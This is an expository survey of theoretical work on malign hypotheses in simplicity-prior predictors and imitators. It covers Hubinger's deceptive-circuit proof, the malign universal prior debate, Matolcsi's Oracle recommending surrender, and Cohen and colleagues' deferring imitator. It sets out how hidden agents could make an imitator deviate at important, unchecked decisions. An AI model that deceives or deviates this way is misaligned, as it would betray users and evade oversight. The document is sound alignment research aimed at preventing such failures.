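Hubinger's proof assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks works by searching for a policy, and that on at least one task this search finds a deceptive policy. It then combines the tasks into a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. One commenter noticed that the proof uses no properties of deception and would work for any other kind of behaviour. Another doubted the first assumption, since a circuit with good rules built in might be faster than one that has to learn them. Hubinger answered that for a large enough family of problems, such as finding the minimum of any convex function, it seems hard to do better than a general search method.

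The counterexample matters for imitation because people learn. If the help-desk worker learns a new software package over a week, an imitator that predicts the worker's replies throughout that week needs a way to learn it too. A time penalty on the whole imitator would not automatically apply to the models its internal learning procedure selects.

Demski gives two further reasons for doubt. A human brain does roughly the same amount of work for each output, so a limit loose enough to allow human-like predictions also allows human-like planning. A malign program could also spread a long calculation, such as recovering an important password, over many steps and stay within the limit at each one. These arguments are informal, and *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* warns that much of the reasoning about time penalties, on both sides, lacks formal proof.

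A time penalty also changes what an honest program does in a new situation. Hubinger imagines a program that predicts how balls bounce in a box. During training, each ball collides only with its close neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of balls for collisions, because one rule for all pairs is simpler than a rule with a restriction. A faster program checks only neighbours. It predicts the training data perfectly but fails as soon as the balls begin to mix. A help-desk program that saves time by never checking for a legal threat, because no customer has made one, would fail in the same way even if it had no goals.

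## Hypotheses in which an outside agent produces the data

A program can be malign even if its code contains no description of an agent or a goal. Suppose it contains only the laws of a simple universe and an instruction to print whatever symbols appear at one place in that universe. If intelligent life evolves there, the inhabitants may work out that a predictor in another universe gives weight to programs like the one that describes their own. They could then write a copy of that predictor's data at the place the program reads, and alter the copy when an important prediction comes up.

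Christiano made this argument in a 2016 essay, *What does the universal prior actually look like?* The "universal prior" is the simplicity prior over all programs. Xu (2020) expanded the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, and Cohen (2021) disputed it in *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*.

To show how an indirect program can be the shortest, Xu imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every character ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to type only the command "exec" this way, since it runs ordinary Python code, and to write the rest in ordinary Python. The resulting program loses any safety features of the new language. Similarly, the shortest program that predicts what a person will type might simulate a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours.

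### From a simple universe to a false prediction

The argument has six steps:

1. Some very short programs describe whole universes with simple laws.
2. In some of these universes, life evolves, becomes intelligent and spreads until it controls most of its surroundings.
3. The inhabitants discover their own physics, notice how short a program for it would be, and conclude that their actions affect the universal prior.
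4. Some of them want to influence other universes, so they look for places where someone is about to base an important decision on that prior.
5. They work out which parts of their universe a short program would be likely to read, and write copies of those predictors' data there.
6. At the important moment, they write something false.

For the first step, Xu uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a fixed rule. In a favourable language, the rule takes about 6 bytes. Xu allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern in an 8-by-8 square and 2 for an instruction to read one cell at regular intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. Xu's range for such a universe is 10 to 1,000 bytes. The starting pattern is the weakest part of this estimate, because Xu has no example of a small pattern that leads to life, only one of 10 cells that grows forever.

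The fifth step relies on programs that can read a universe in strange ways. One of Xu's examples is a program that simulates our universe and, starting in the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. By moving iron, we could make it print any sequence of 1s and 0s. The program has very little weight because it is long, so agents who wanted influence would look for shorter ones. In the Game of Life, they might choose one that reads the cells that were on at the beginning.

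The recipe for deviating hypotheses needs extra bits to specify when to deviate and what to do instead. The program here contains neither specification, because the agents that evolve choose when to deviate and what false prediction to make. Xu uses this to answer the objection that a program that turns malign must be longer than one that stays honest.

Christiano also argued that evidence would not wear the agents' weight down. Suppose the programs that contain them have a combined starting weight of c, and the agents pick a target at random from the predictors they care about, so that the record x appears with probability q(x). After the record x, their posterior weight is c × q(x)/M(x), where M is the whole mixture. Averaging the logarithm over the targets gives

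E[log2 (posterior weight)] = log2 c + KL divergence between q and M ≥ log2 c,

because a KL divergence is never negative. As long as the agents copy faithfully, their average log weight can't fall below where it started. Christiano thought that c might plausibly be more than one in a million or one in a billion, once we set aside programs that do nothing interesting.

### Adding up the bits

A direct explanation of the data has to describe our universe, which takes P bits, and then locate their source in it, which takes L bits. L can be large because it has to cover the place, the time and how a physical object, such as a region of a hard drive, represents zeros and ones.

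The outside-agent explanation uses A bits to specify the agents' universe, a way of reading symbols from it that they can control, and their choice to interfere. It also has to pick out our data from everything the agents copy. If they copied data from anywhere in any universe, with simpler sources copied more often, this would take another P + L bits. The outside-agent explanation would then be A bits longer than the direct one, so a simplicity prior would always favor the direct one.

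But the agents have no interest in data from the inside of a star. Suppose they copy only data that feed important decisions, and that such data have a fraction 2^(−s) of the direct explanations' total weight. Ignoring the rest saves the agents s bits, so

length with outside agents − length of direct explanation = A − s.

The dispute is over whether s is larger than A. For example, if P is 200 bits, L is 400 and A is 130, the direct explanation takes 600 bits. If s is 100, the agents' explanation takes 630 bits, so the direct one has about a billion times the weight. If s is 160, the agents' explanation takes 570 bits and has about a billion times the weight of the direct one.

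Xu estimates two parts of the saving. A civilisation would care only about predictors whose programming language makes its own universe short, which might be one in a million or one in a billion. Perhaps one decision in a thousand is important enough to bother with. Together these save 30 to 40 bits, which wouldn't pay for a 128-bit universe. (Xu suggests that users could remove some of this saving by letting an obscure detail of history determine the language, so that the agents would find it costly to predict.)

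Most of the saving would therefore have to come from ignoring places where nobody uses the prior. Xu guesses that a predictor's observations would contain at least a megabyte of information by the time they showed that it was using this prior for an important decision. This guess isn't a measurement of s, and Xu admits that the reasoning may be backwards.

Christiano preferred to estimate the bits that remain after the saving, roughly the logarithm of the number of predictions the agents want to influence. If they choose equally among a trillion predictions, picking out ours takes about 40 bits. In the example above, their explanation would take 170 bits and the direct one 600. This is why Christiano thought their explanation was clearly shorter.

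These calculations apply to a predictor that must account for everything a camera records. The help-desk imitator predicts only the worker's replies, so a program could locate the data by searching a simulated universe for the customers' messages. Under either explanation, the program would then need fewer bits to specify the data's location.

### An honest program that samples the same worlds

Christiano begins the argument by pointing out that locating a camera's data takes many bits, which leaves room for a shorter explanation. Cohen and Hutter object that the agents face the same difficulty, since they also have to find the right place. In the notation above, P + L appears in both lengths, so only the saving s can help the agents.

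Their main reply is that an honest program can save the same bits. It can choose at random from the data used in important decisions, without simulating anyone who wants to do so. If defining such data takes I bits, the three explanations compare as follows.

| Explanation | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Direct | P + L |
| Outside agents copy important data | A + P + L − s |
| Program samples important data itself | I + P + L − s |

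If I is smaller than A, the third explanation is shorter than the second for any value of s. Cohen and Hutter think it is much shorter. An intelligent civilisation would carry out Christiano's scheme only if its members were also willing to commit the resources and accept that it would likely fail and that they could never check whether it had worked.

Christiano anticipated a rival of this kind in 2016. To define the right data, a program has to describe the universal prior, and he thought that even a simple interpreter would be far longer than the simplest universes in the same language. Cohen replied that this overhead applies to the agents too, because advanced life needs a universe that can support general computation. Universes that organise themselves into a useful calculation should therefore be at least as common as universes that organise themselves into life.

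In the comments on the 2021 post, Cohen gave a numerical estimate for each part. The ranges show where Cohen was 50% confident the estimates would end up after another hour of work.

| What the program has to pay for | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Agents evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program prints nothing before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control the output | 40 | 18–150 |
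| They decide to copy data behind important decisions | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to deviate later | 5 | 1–12 |
| **Total with outside agents** | **96** | |
| **Honest program that samples important data** | **30** | 18–100 |

A gap of 66 bits would give the honest program about 7 × 10^19 times the weight of the malign one.

The largest item is the guess about the output rule, which turns the state of a universe into printed symbols. The rule has no effect on the universe, so the universe's inhabitants can't observe it. In one of Cohen's examples, they face 3^80 equally likely rules, or 127 bits of uncertainty that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

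Christiano replied that the agents don't need to find the one true rule, because they can write the same message in many places and ignore rules that nobody could control. The direct explanation also needs a complicated rule, because reading a hard drive on a moving planet takes many extra instructions. The agents would be trying to make their message easy to read from outside the universe, which the people who built the drive never tried to do. Cohen then lowered the figure from 40 bits to 25.

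Christiano also proposed a different malign program, which searches many universes for patterns that look like deliberate signals and prints what they spell out. Christiano thought it was very likely shorter than any program that searches for important decisions. Cohen's "very preliminary" view was that the two were within 8 to 15 bits of each other. If the honest program were shorter by that much, it would get between 256 and about 33,000 times the weight, but if it were longer by that much, the agents would control the imitator almost entirely. Christiano and Cohen did not settle which program is shorter.

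Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about how many civilisations would try. Cohen's last two items for the agents add up to 20 bits, or one civilisation in a million, which Christiano found surprisingly low but not indefensible. Christiano noted that a civilisation could reduce the resources it expects to spend by going ahead with a probability of only 1%, which adds less than 7 bits to the agents' total. Cohen compared this to buying a pair of shoes with a probability of 1%, which reduces the expected price and the expected benefit by the same factor. But influence over a prediction isn't proportional to weight. If the agents outweigh the honest programs by 1,000 to 1, they control 99.9% of the prediction, and halving their weight only reduces this to 99.8%.

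### Wyeth's list of requirements

Wyeth had rejected Christiano's argument because the agents, like everyone else, must specify our planet. In 2025 he partly accepted it after conversations at a conference, particularly with the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Wyeth calls the agents' universe Adversaria and the predictor's universe Predictoria. Adversaria's inhabitants care only about decision makers, so their hypothesis doesn't have to separately specify most of the information needed to locate one.

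Wyeth also argues that the agents' advantage can't be very large. Intelligent life fills Adversaria, so a description of Adversaria needs only a few more bits to define intelligence. Given that definition, pointing to our planet in Predictoria takes few bits. An honest program could therefore use Adversaria as a definition without depending on what its inhabitants want. In the notation above, I is at most A plus a few bits. The exact number of bits is unknown, and each one doubles the agents' relative weight.

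The argument still needs a good deal to go right. According to Wyeth, Adversaria has to:

- have a short description;
- evolve intelligent life by itself, because a program that spelled out what intelligence is could more simply point to the predictor;
- do so fairly early, because late moments can take many bits to specify;
- produce inhabitants who care very much about influencing other mathematically possible universes, which Wyeth suspects is a philosophical mistake;
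- have enough computing power to run many simulations;
- perhaps coordinate with other civilisations that have the same plan.

Predictoria has to be computable and preferably simple, and the predictor there has to be able to reason about Adversaria.

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than others. Xu points out that a late moment need not need a long description, since some large numbers have short ones. Xu also suggests that a hundred civilisations with conflicting aims might avoid cancelling one another out if each acted with a probability of 1%. Each would then receive a hundredth of the gains on average.

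The requirement that the two universes reason about each other is harder to meet. *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?* (2024) objects that nobody in a computable universe can compute the universal prior, so the agents could not simulate anyone who uses it exactly. Christiano's version is about predictors that reason abstractly about the prior without computing it. The agents would then have to guess what such a predictor would conclude, and the predictor would have to guess what the agents had done.

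Running many simulations gives the agents little advantage. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, imagines Adversaria running a trillion copies of Predictoria. Specifying one of them takes about 40 bits, which cuts each copy's weight by a factor of about a trillion. Together, the copies therefore have about the same weight as a single copy that needs no such specification.

Wyeth thinks that even if all the requirements were met, Adversaria would start with no great advantage over other explanations and would lose weight as time passed without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'", and that the question may be purely academic, because any real system would use an approximation and the argument may not apply to it.

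### Whether a sound reasoner would share the suspicion

If the simplest explanation of the data is that outside agents are producing them, perhaps we should believe it too. The imitator would then be right to expect interference, and nobody would have attacked it. Wyeth used to think this. Cohen and Hutter use the same idea in reverse. They argue that if an explanation with outside agents were simpler than one without them, we ought to conclude that something like Descartes' demon has been producing our experiences.

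The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy took a similar view in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* and then withdrew it. Kosoy's reason concerns bridge rules, the instructions that connect a description of the world to the data a predictor receives. Solomonoff's hypotheses have to predict the predictor's own input, so they must include these rules, which makes them more complex. Kosoy calls such a predictor "cartesian".

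In a review of Xu's post, Kosoy explains the consequences with a story. Seven wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. The being wonders why it finds itself in this position rather than that of a village milkmaid. It realises that people in many simple universes would have a motive to simulate its exact point of view, because its decisions will determine what happens to the wizards' world. The simulation hypothesis explains very well why the being finds itself in this position, though it doesn't explain the laws of that world any better. A milkmaid who knew the same physics would have much less reason to believe that she is being simulated.

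A user and a predictor can therefore disagree without either misapplying Bayes' rule. The user knows that engineers built the predictor and connected it to a camera. Wyeth describes a Solomonoff predictor as surprised to find itself running inside a robot, because a hypothesis that includes this fact needs extra bits to specify it. The objection fails to the extent that the agents' advantage comes from these extra bits. If the agents would still have an advantage without them, we should also suspect that an outside agent is producing the data.

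Kosoy thinks the risk extends beyond Solomonoff's method to any cartesian predictor that prefers simple explanations and is intelligent enough to work out what civilisations in simple universes would do. A penalty on running time would not remove the risk, because the predictor can reason about such civilisations without simulating them in full.

### Kosoy's combined prior

In the same comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy proposed a prior that treats physics and bridge rules differently. The laws of physics should be short but may take a long time to run. A bridge rule should be quick to run but may be long. A hypothesis is drawn as follows:

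1. Draw a program h from Solomonoff's prior, to serve as the physics.
2. Choose a whole number n with probability proportional to n^(−1−α), where α is much smaller than 1.
3. Draw a finite automaton with n states at random, to serve as the bridge rule. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and moves between a fixed number of states.
4. Feed the output of h to the automaton, and use the result as the prediction.

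The second step allows for very large bridge rules. With α = 0.01, about 87% of the weight goes to automata with more than a million states. Kosoy argued that the agents gain nothing by needing only a small bridge rule, since every hypothesis now has a large one. The new prior differs from an ordinary simplicity prior only by a constant factor, but the agents' advantage under the ordinary prior is also only a constant factor.

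Christiano had tried something similar and found a loophole. A hypothesis could describe a giant universe in which every possible computation takes place, then use the bridge rule to pick out the relevant one. Kosoy answered that such a hypothesis would have a low prior probability. Selecting a program of length n requires a particular automaton with at least about n states, and the chance that a random automaton with m states contains it is roughly m^(−n). For n = 100 and m = 1,000, that is about 2^(−997), compared with 2^(−100) for drawing the program directly.

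However, the same estimate suggests that a complicated bridge rule would also give the direct explanation a large complexity penalty, unless many different automata would work. Kosoy expected a theorem showing that two predictors with this prior would reach similar conclusions if they were in the same universe and had roughly the same information, but did not prove it.

Christiano worried more broadly that a prior can be wrong in ways other than its bridge rules, such as its choice of programming language or its failure to give extra weight to important decisions, and that agents could exploit any gap the designer left. Kosoy thought many such gaps would be harmless, because agents who evolve in the kind of universe a prior favours will tend to share its bias and aim at universes like their own, which makes them less of a threat to ours.

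Kosoy later developed infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory whose hypotheses need no bridge rules. In the discussion of Xu's post, Kosoy said that the theory would take away malign hypotheses' "astronomical advantage" in length, though it would not eliminate them.

### The same argument without Solomonoff's prior

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the simplicity prior isn't essential to the argument. In Matolcsi's story, humanity builds a superintelligent Oracle that honestly predicts the observable results of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands territory. People ask the Oracle how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in.

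By any ordinary calculation, they should fight. But the Oracle reasons that simulating an Oracle at a turning point in history takes little compute, so there may be millions of simulated Oracles for every real one. It concludes that it is probably in a simulation whose creators want to influence real Oracles. It then estimates what such creators usually want, and finds that their values are closer to the aliens' than to ours. The creators would presumably show it a disappointed president if it recommended war and a satisfied one if it recommended surrender. The Oracle therefore predicts that the president will approve if it recommends surrender.

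Matolcsi's version of the argument relies on many simulations that take little compute, rather than on short descriptions as Christiano's does. Matolcsi identifies two mistakes in how people used the Oracle. One was overlooking that the Oracle and the people have different grounds for thinking they are simulated. For example, a farmer whose land goes to the aliens can reasonably doubt that anyone would simulate a farmer to influence an Oracle.

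The second mistake, which Matolcsi considers more serious, was to ask for probabilities when expected value was what mattered. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 Oracles in this position are simulated, but the real one's decision affects a million times as much as each simulated one's. The real case then counts for about 1,000 times as much as all the simulated ones together, so the sensible policy is to act as if the situation is real.

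This remedy suits a system that chooses actions by their expected value. It doesn't help a pure imitator, which samples its actions from the probabilities regardless of the stakes. An imitator that assigned a 99.9% probability to being in a simulation would imitate the simulators' version of the demonstrator 99.9% of the time.

Matolcsi makes a good case that the argument can survive without the universal prior, but in that version the Oracle has to think about its own situation and be persuaded. In Christiano's version, the agents gain control through the weights alone, and the imitator need not reason about them. Matolcsi also says that probably none of this matters in the real world, at least in the medium term, because relying on such an Oracle is dangerous for more ordinary reasons.

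### The price of one wrong prediction

When the worker replies to a message, any program that ruled out that reply loses all its weight, whether or not it contains agents. Suppose the outside-agent programs outweigh the honest ones by 1,024 to 1. Even if the agents spread their false predictions over many messages, the total loss is at most 10 bits, or 6.9 nats. An imitator that drew a guess before each of the worker's replies would therefore make at most 6.9 wrong guesses on average because of the agents, or about 69 if their advantage were 100 bits.

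One reviewer of Xu's post concluded from bounds of this kind that the problem must disappear with enough data, since the agents can't use their influence without losing it. Another commenter replied that the agents could save their false predictions for important decisions on which the user gets no feedback, but doubted that the problem would matter much in realistic cases. Christiano similarly told Cohen that the data would eventually refute such programs, but only after the critical prediction.

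Cohen doubted that the agents would want to deviate. If they believe that their world continues only while its output matches the data, they would expect a false prediction to end it, and most of the population would oppose making one. The 5 bits in Cohen's table mean that 31 of every 32 civilisations that try to control their output are only trying to survive. Christiano answered that the predictor only reasons about what these programs would print and nobody runs them all, so a false prediction would not end any world.

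*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a case close to imitation in which feedback comes too late. People ask a predictor what a person in a sealed room will write after a year of thought, so that they can use the answer now. The real answer would expose a false prediction, but only a year later. At the help desk, no real answer ever arrives for the messages that the imitator handles itself, so the agents can repeat a false prediction there without penalty.

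## An imitator that defers when plausible hypotheses disagree

A malign hypothesis can make a false prediction without losing posterior weight if the demonstrator never shows the correct action. An imitator can prevent this by handing control to the demonstrator whenever its leading hypotheses disagree. Cohen and colleagues designed such an imitator and proved that it defers less often over time and is unlikely ever to do something the demonstrator would never do. Its weakness is that it may have to defer many times before deferrals become rare.

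### How the imitator decides when to ask

The designer picks a small number α (alpha) between 0 and 1. At each step, the imitator then does the following:

1. Rank the hypotheses by posterior weight, counting only the demonstrator's own actions as evidence.
2. Keep every hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. These hypotheses form the top set.
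3. Give each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set gives it.
4. Add up these lowest probabilities. If the total is less than 1, use the missing probability to ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

The top set is always finite, even if the list of hypotheses is infinite. The hypothesis in nth place has at most 1/n of the combined weight of the first n, so it can't qualify once n exceeds 1/α. With α = 0.0001, the top set contains at most 10,000 hypotheses at any step.

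Suppose the imitator has three hypotheses about how the help-desk worker handles messages in French.

| Hypothesis | Posterior weight | Probability of answering | Probability of forwarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually answers | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Answers slightly more than half | 9.5% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Always forwards | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |

With α = 0.01, "always forwards" is left out of the top set because it has less than 1% of the total weight. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it, which is 60% for answering and 10% for forwarding. It asks the worker with the remaining 30% probability. A Bayes mixture would answer with probability 86.7% and would never ask.

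If the imitator asks and the worker forwards the message, the three weights become 67.7%, 28.6% and 3.8%. "Always forwards" now enters the top set and lowers the minimum probability of answering to zero. At the next French message, the imitator forwards with probability 10% and asks with probability 90%.

The same procedure also handles the worker's untested exception for legal threats. In that example, "always answers" had almost all the weight, and the true rule had only 1/4,097, or about 0.00024. With α = 0.0001, the true rule is in the top set. One hypothesis gives forwarding zero probability and the other gives answering zero probability, so the lowest probability for each action is zero and the imitator is certain to ask. With α = 0.001, the true rule would have been left out of the top set and the imitator would have answered.

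In effect, α sets how many extra bits a deviation can have before the imitator ignores it. An α of 0.0001 corresponds to a limit of about 13 bits.

In favourable conditions, this caution requires few questions. Suppose the worker follows a deterministic rule H, and its only remaining rivals are versions of H that switch to some other fixed behaviour after an event. If the instructions joining H to the other behaviour take 5 bits, these rivals together have at most 1/32 of H's weight. A rival needs at least α times H's weight to enter the top set, so with α = 0.0001, at most 312 of them ever can, since 1/(32 × 0.0001) = 312.5. Every question eliminates at least one, so the imitator asks at most 312 questions in total.

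### The limit on questions

The general theorem makes no such assumptions about the rivals, and its limit is enormous. Let A be the number of available actions and w the true hypothesis's starting weight. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum over all steps of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³.

For two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the right-hand side is 2 × 2,412 × 10^12, or about 4.8 × 10^15. At one message per second, the imitator could ask about every message for 150 million years without exceeding it.

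Because the sum cubes each probability of asking, it can be finite even if the imitator asks infinitely many questions. A step at which the imitator is certain to ask adds 1, and a step at which it asks with probability 10% adds only 0.001. If the probability of asking at step t were 1/√t, the sum would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in the first million steps and would keep asking forever. The theorem does guarantee that the average rate of asking tends to zero.

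The disagreement is cubed because of how the imitator gets data. In ordinary sequence prediction, where every step supplies data, the theorem limits the sum of squared disagreement within the top set. This imitator gets data only when it asks, and it asks with probability equal to the disagreement, which contributes the third factor.

Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate. They found only a roundabout proof and don't know whether a better one would remove the dependence.

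### Keeping the true hypothesis in the top set

The remaining guarantees depend on the true hypothesis staying in the top set. The probability that it does so at every step, forever, is at least

1 − α/w.

With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, this is 99%.

The proof follows the reciprocal of the true hypothesis's posterior weight. Call that weight v. When the demonstrator takes action a, Bayes' rule multiplies v by μ(a)/M(a), where μ(a) and M(a) are the probabilities that the demonstrator and the mixture gave to a. Averaging the new reciprocal over the demonstrator's possible actions gives

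sum over a of μ(a) × M(a) / (v × μ(a)) = (1/v) × (sum over a of M(a)) ≤ 1/v.

The reciprocal therefore never rises on average. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. In the example above, the price starts at 1/0.01 = 100. If it had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 10,000, an investor could buy at 100, sell at 10,000 and expect a profit. So the true hypothesis's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to α = 1/10,000. While its weight is above α, the true hypothesis is always in the top set, because the combined weight of all the hypotheses is at most 1.

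### What the demonstrator would never do

As long as the true hypothesis is in the top set, the lowest probability for an action can't be higher than the demonstrator's own. The imitator can also reach an action by asking, and then the demonstrator chooses. If q is the probability of asking, then for every action

imitator's overall probability ≤ (1 + q) × demonstrator's probability.

An action the demonstrator would never take therefore has probability zero. Combined with the previous theorem, this limits the chance that the imitator ever takes such an action to at most α/w, or 1% in the example. This guarantee is much stronger than the limit on total error. For a 1,000-bit demonstrator, that limit was 693 nats, which allowed about 150 such actions, each taken with 99% probability.

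A malign hypothesis can still make the imitator ask and can shift the odds between actions the demonstrator might really take. Suppose the worker would answer or forward a message with equal probability, and a malign hypothesis gives forwarding a probability of 0.9. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability either hypothesis gives it, so it answers with probability 0.1, forwards with probability 0.5, and asks the worker with the remaining 0.4. The worker forwards half of the messages the imitator asks about, which raises the overall probability of forwarding from 0.5 to 0.7. Each question may also lower the malign hypothesis's weight.

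Repeated shifts can add up, but if the probabilities of asking over the coming month total at most 0.7 whatever happens, no event that month can become more than about twice as likely as it would be under the demonstrator. This bound leaves aside histories in which the true hypothesis drops out. It also requires a condition that Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts differently depending on who chose an action. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy pointed out that an AI taking an action and a person taking the same action are physically different events, and that an attack might exploit the difference.

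Cohen and colleagues also prove a theorem about rare events that doesn't require knowing the future probabilities of asking. Over any fixed number of steps, as an event's probability under the demonstrator tends to zero, so does its probability under the imitator. The theorem matters in principle because, unlike earlier theorems about imitation, it assumes no upper limit on how bad an event can be. But its bound is extremely weak in practice. With the numbers above, the bound for an event at the first step drops below 100% only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is less than about 10^(−73,000). The simple inequality shows that such an event is at most twice as likely under the imitator as under the demonstrator.

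Another of their theorems bounds the KL divergence between whole histories, in the opposite direction from the one used for total error. This divergence is an average over histories that the imitator generates, so it would be infinite if the imitator could do something the demonstrator never would. The bound grows only as t^(2/3), where t is the number of steps, so the divergence per step tends to zero.

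In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues propose using this imitator to restrain a reward-seeking system.

### A toy run far below the limit

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on the travel agent with three fussy clients, using 531,441 hypotheses and an α of 10^(−14). On average, a client requests a restaurant at three of every eight steps, or about 12,300 times in a run of 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked the agent an average of 487 times per run, or on about 4% of requests.

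Each simulated client leaves if the recommendations ever fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own. A client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after a single restaurant without one. No client left in any of the runs.

The imitator was still cautious after 1,000 steps. With one combination of features for the second client, the hypotheses in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The leading hypothesis gave 0.22, but the imitator used the lowest figure, 0.11.

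If all the hypotheses started with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about 2 × 10^50. The theorem limits a sum of cubed probabilities, and a cubed probability is never larger than the original probability, so the sum was probably no more than about 487 over these runs. Even the earlier example's limit of 4.8 × 10^15 is about ten trillion times larger than 487.

The toy run is encouraging about typical behaviour, but it is an easy test. Every hypothesis makes fixed predictions about each client's preferences, so a wrong one starts losing weight after a few requests from that client. None matches the agent perfectly for 30,000 steps and then diverges from her, which is the case the algorithm was meant to handle.

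### Why unanimity costs more than a vote

A mixture of hypotheses predicts by something like a weighted vote. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) shows the advantage of voting in a simple case, where every hypothesis predicts a definite sequence of zeros and ones and one of them is right. With 1,024 hypotheses, a learner that follows the majority makes at most 10 errors, because each error eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. A learner that follows the first hypothesis on the list until it fails, then moves to the next survivor, can make 1,023 errors.

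MAP prediction, which uses only the hypothesis with the highest posterior weight, has the second learner's problem. A mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w), while the bound for MAP prediction is of order 1/w. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, proved that the MAP error is finite, but with bounds exponentially worse than the mixture's. *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* adds that the gap is "no proof artifact", because examples that reach the bound are easy to construct.

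The imitator that asks has a similar problem, because a single hypothesis in the top set that disagrees with the others is enough to trigger a question. The theorem's limit is even larger than the one for MAP prediction. α must be smaller than w, so the factor of 1/α³ makes the limit grow at least as fast as 1/w⁴ as w shrinks. For a 1,000-bit demonstrator with a starting weight of 2^(−1000), the mixture's total error is at most 693 nats, while the limit for MAP prediction has about 302 digits. For the deferring imitator, with α set to a hundredth of w, the limit has more than 1,200 digits.

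Christiano's example shows why some of this deferral is unavoidable. A learner has N hypotheses about a deterministic demonstrator, one of which is true, and faces N decisions. On one decision, all N − 1 false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, one false hypothesis predicts a wrong action and the rest predict the right one. The learner doesn't know in advance which decision is dangerous.

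At each decision, the learner sees one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others. The disagreeing hypothesis is usually wrong, but once it is the only one that is right. If N is 1,000, a learner that follows the majority makes a single mistake, which is the catastrophe. A learner that must avoid the catastrophe has to ask about essentially all 1,000 decisions. Cohen agreed with this conclusion, but noted that the decisions aren't perfectly symmetrical because the learner will have eliminated some false hypotheses partway through. In the worst case, the learner must ask at least on the order of 1/w questions.

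Christiano thought that the true demonstrator's weight was probably below 2^(−10^14), so even this unavoidable cost would be hopeless without some further assumption.

Learning theorists have studied the same trade-off under the name KWIK, for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner may say "I don't know", but any prediction it makes must be right. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) gives the example of finding the one n-bit string with a special label. A learner that has to be certain may need 2^n − 1 examples, more than a million for n = 20, while one that always guesses "not special" makes a single mistake.

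Allowing a learner even a few mistakes can greatly reduce how often it must abstain and ask. *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions* (2016) describes an earlier algorithm that makes at most k mistakes and abstains at most (k + 1) × N^(1/(k+1)) times, where N is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, a learner that allows no mistakes may abstain 999,999 times. Allowing one mistake lowers the limit to 2,000, and allowing two lowers it to 300. But abstaining less often doesn't help if the first mistake could be catastrophic.

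### Kosoy's rule for asking less often

Kosoy proposed a rule that makes the learner defer only when malign hypotheses could change the outcome. It applies to deterministic hypotheses and two actions. Delta (δ) is a lower bound on the true hypothesis's starting weight, and the learner discards every hypothesis with less weight than δ. Epsilon (ε) is an upper bound on the combined starting weight of all the malign hypotheses.

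At each step, the learner adds up the starting weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict each action. It then acts as follows:

- If one action has no support, take the other.
- If one action leads by more than ε, take it.
- Otherwise, ask.

Suppose ε is 0.01. If hypotheses with a total weight of 0.50 predict "answer" and others with a total weight of 0.30 predict "forward", the learner chooses "answer" without asking. Malign hypotheses have too little weight to produce a lead of 0.20, so the learner would have made the same choice using only the honest ones. If the totals are instead 0.302 and 0.298, the malign hypotheses could have decided the outcome, so the learner asks.

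The number of questions grows roughly as

log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

The first term covers the early period, when the surviving weight is much larger than ε. The imitator then asks a question only if the two sides are almost equal, so the answer eliminates about half of the surviving weight. Once the surviving weight has fallen to about ε, a question may eliminate only a single hypothesis. Since every hypothesis has weight at least δ, at most about ε/δ of them remain at that point.

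This can greatly reduce the number of questions. If δ is 2^(−1000) and ε is 2^(−990), the formula gives about 990 + 1,024 = 2,014 questions, while a learner that required unanimity could need about 2^1000.

Christiano accepted that the rule solves the problem for deterministic demonstrators, but expected a random demonstrator to require about (ε/δ)² questions. His reason was that malign hypotheses could then deviate through many small shifts in probability. If ε/δ were 1,000, the imitator would need about a million questions. Cohen was less sure that the argument would extend to random demonstrators at all, since probabilities that tend to zero can still have an infinite sum.

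Kosoy's rule also assumes that any predictor without malign hypotheses is safe, and Kosoy wanted a formal justification for this. The legal-threat example shows why the assumption needs justifying. The hypothesis "always answers" isn't malign, but it has so much more weight than the true rule that Kosoy's learner may answer the first legal threat without asking. The deferring imitator asks because plausible hypotheses disagree, whether the dissenting ones are malign or have the right rule for a new situation.

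### How large the ratio is

The disagreement about ε/δ comes from the unsettled question of whether malign programs are shorter than honest ones. Christiano assigned significant probability to a ratio of 2^100 or more, which would allow about 10^30 questions. If Cohen is right that the honest program is shorter, the ratio could be small.

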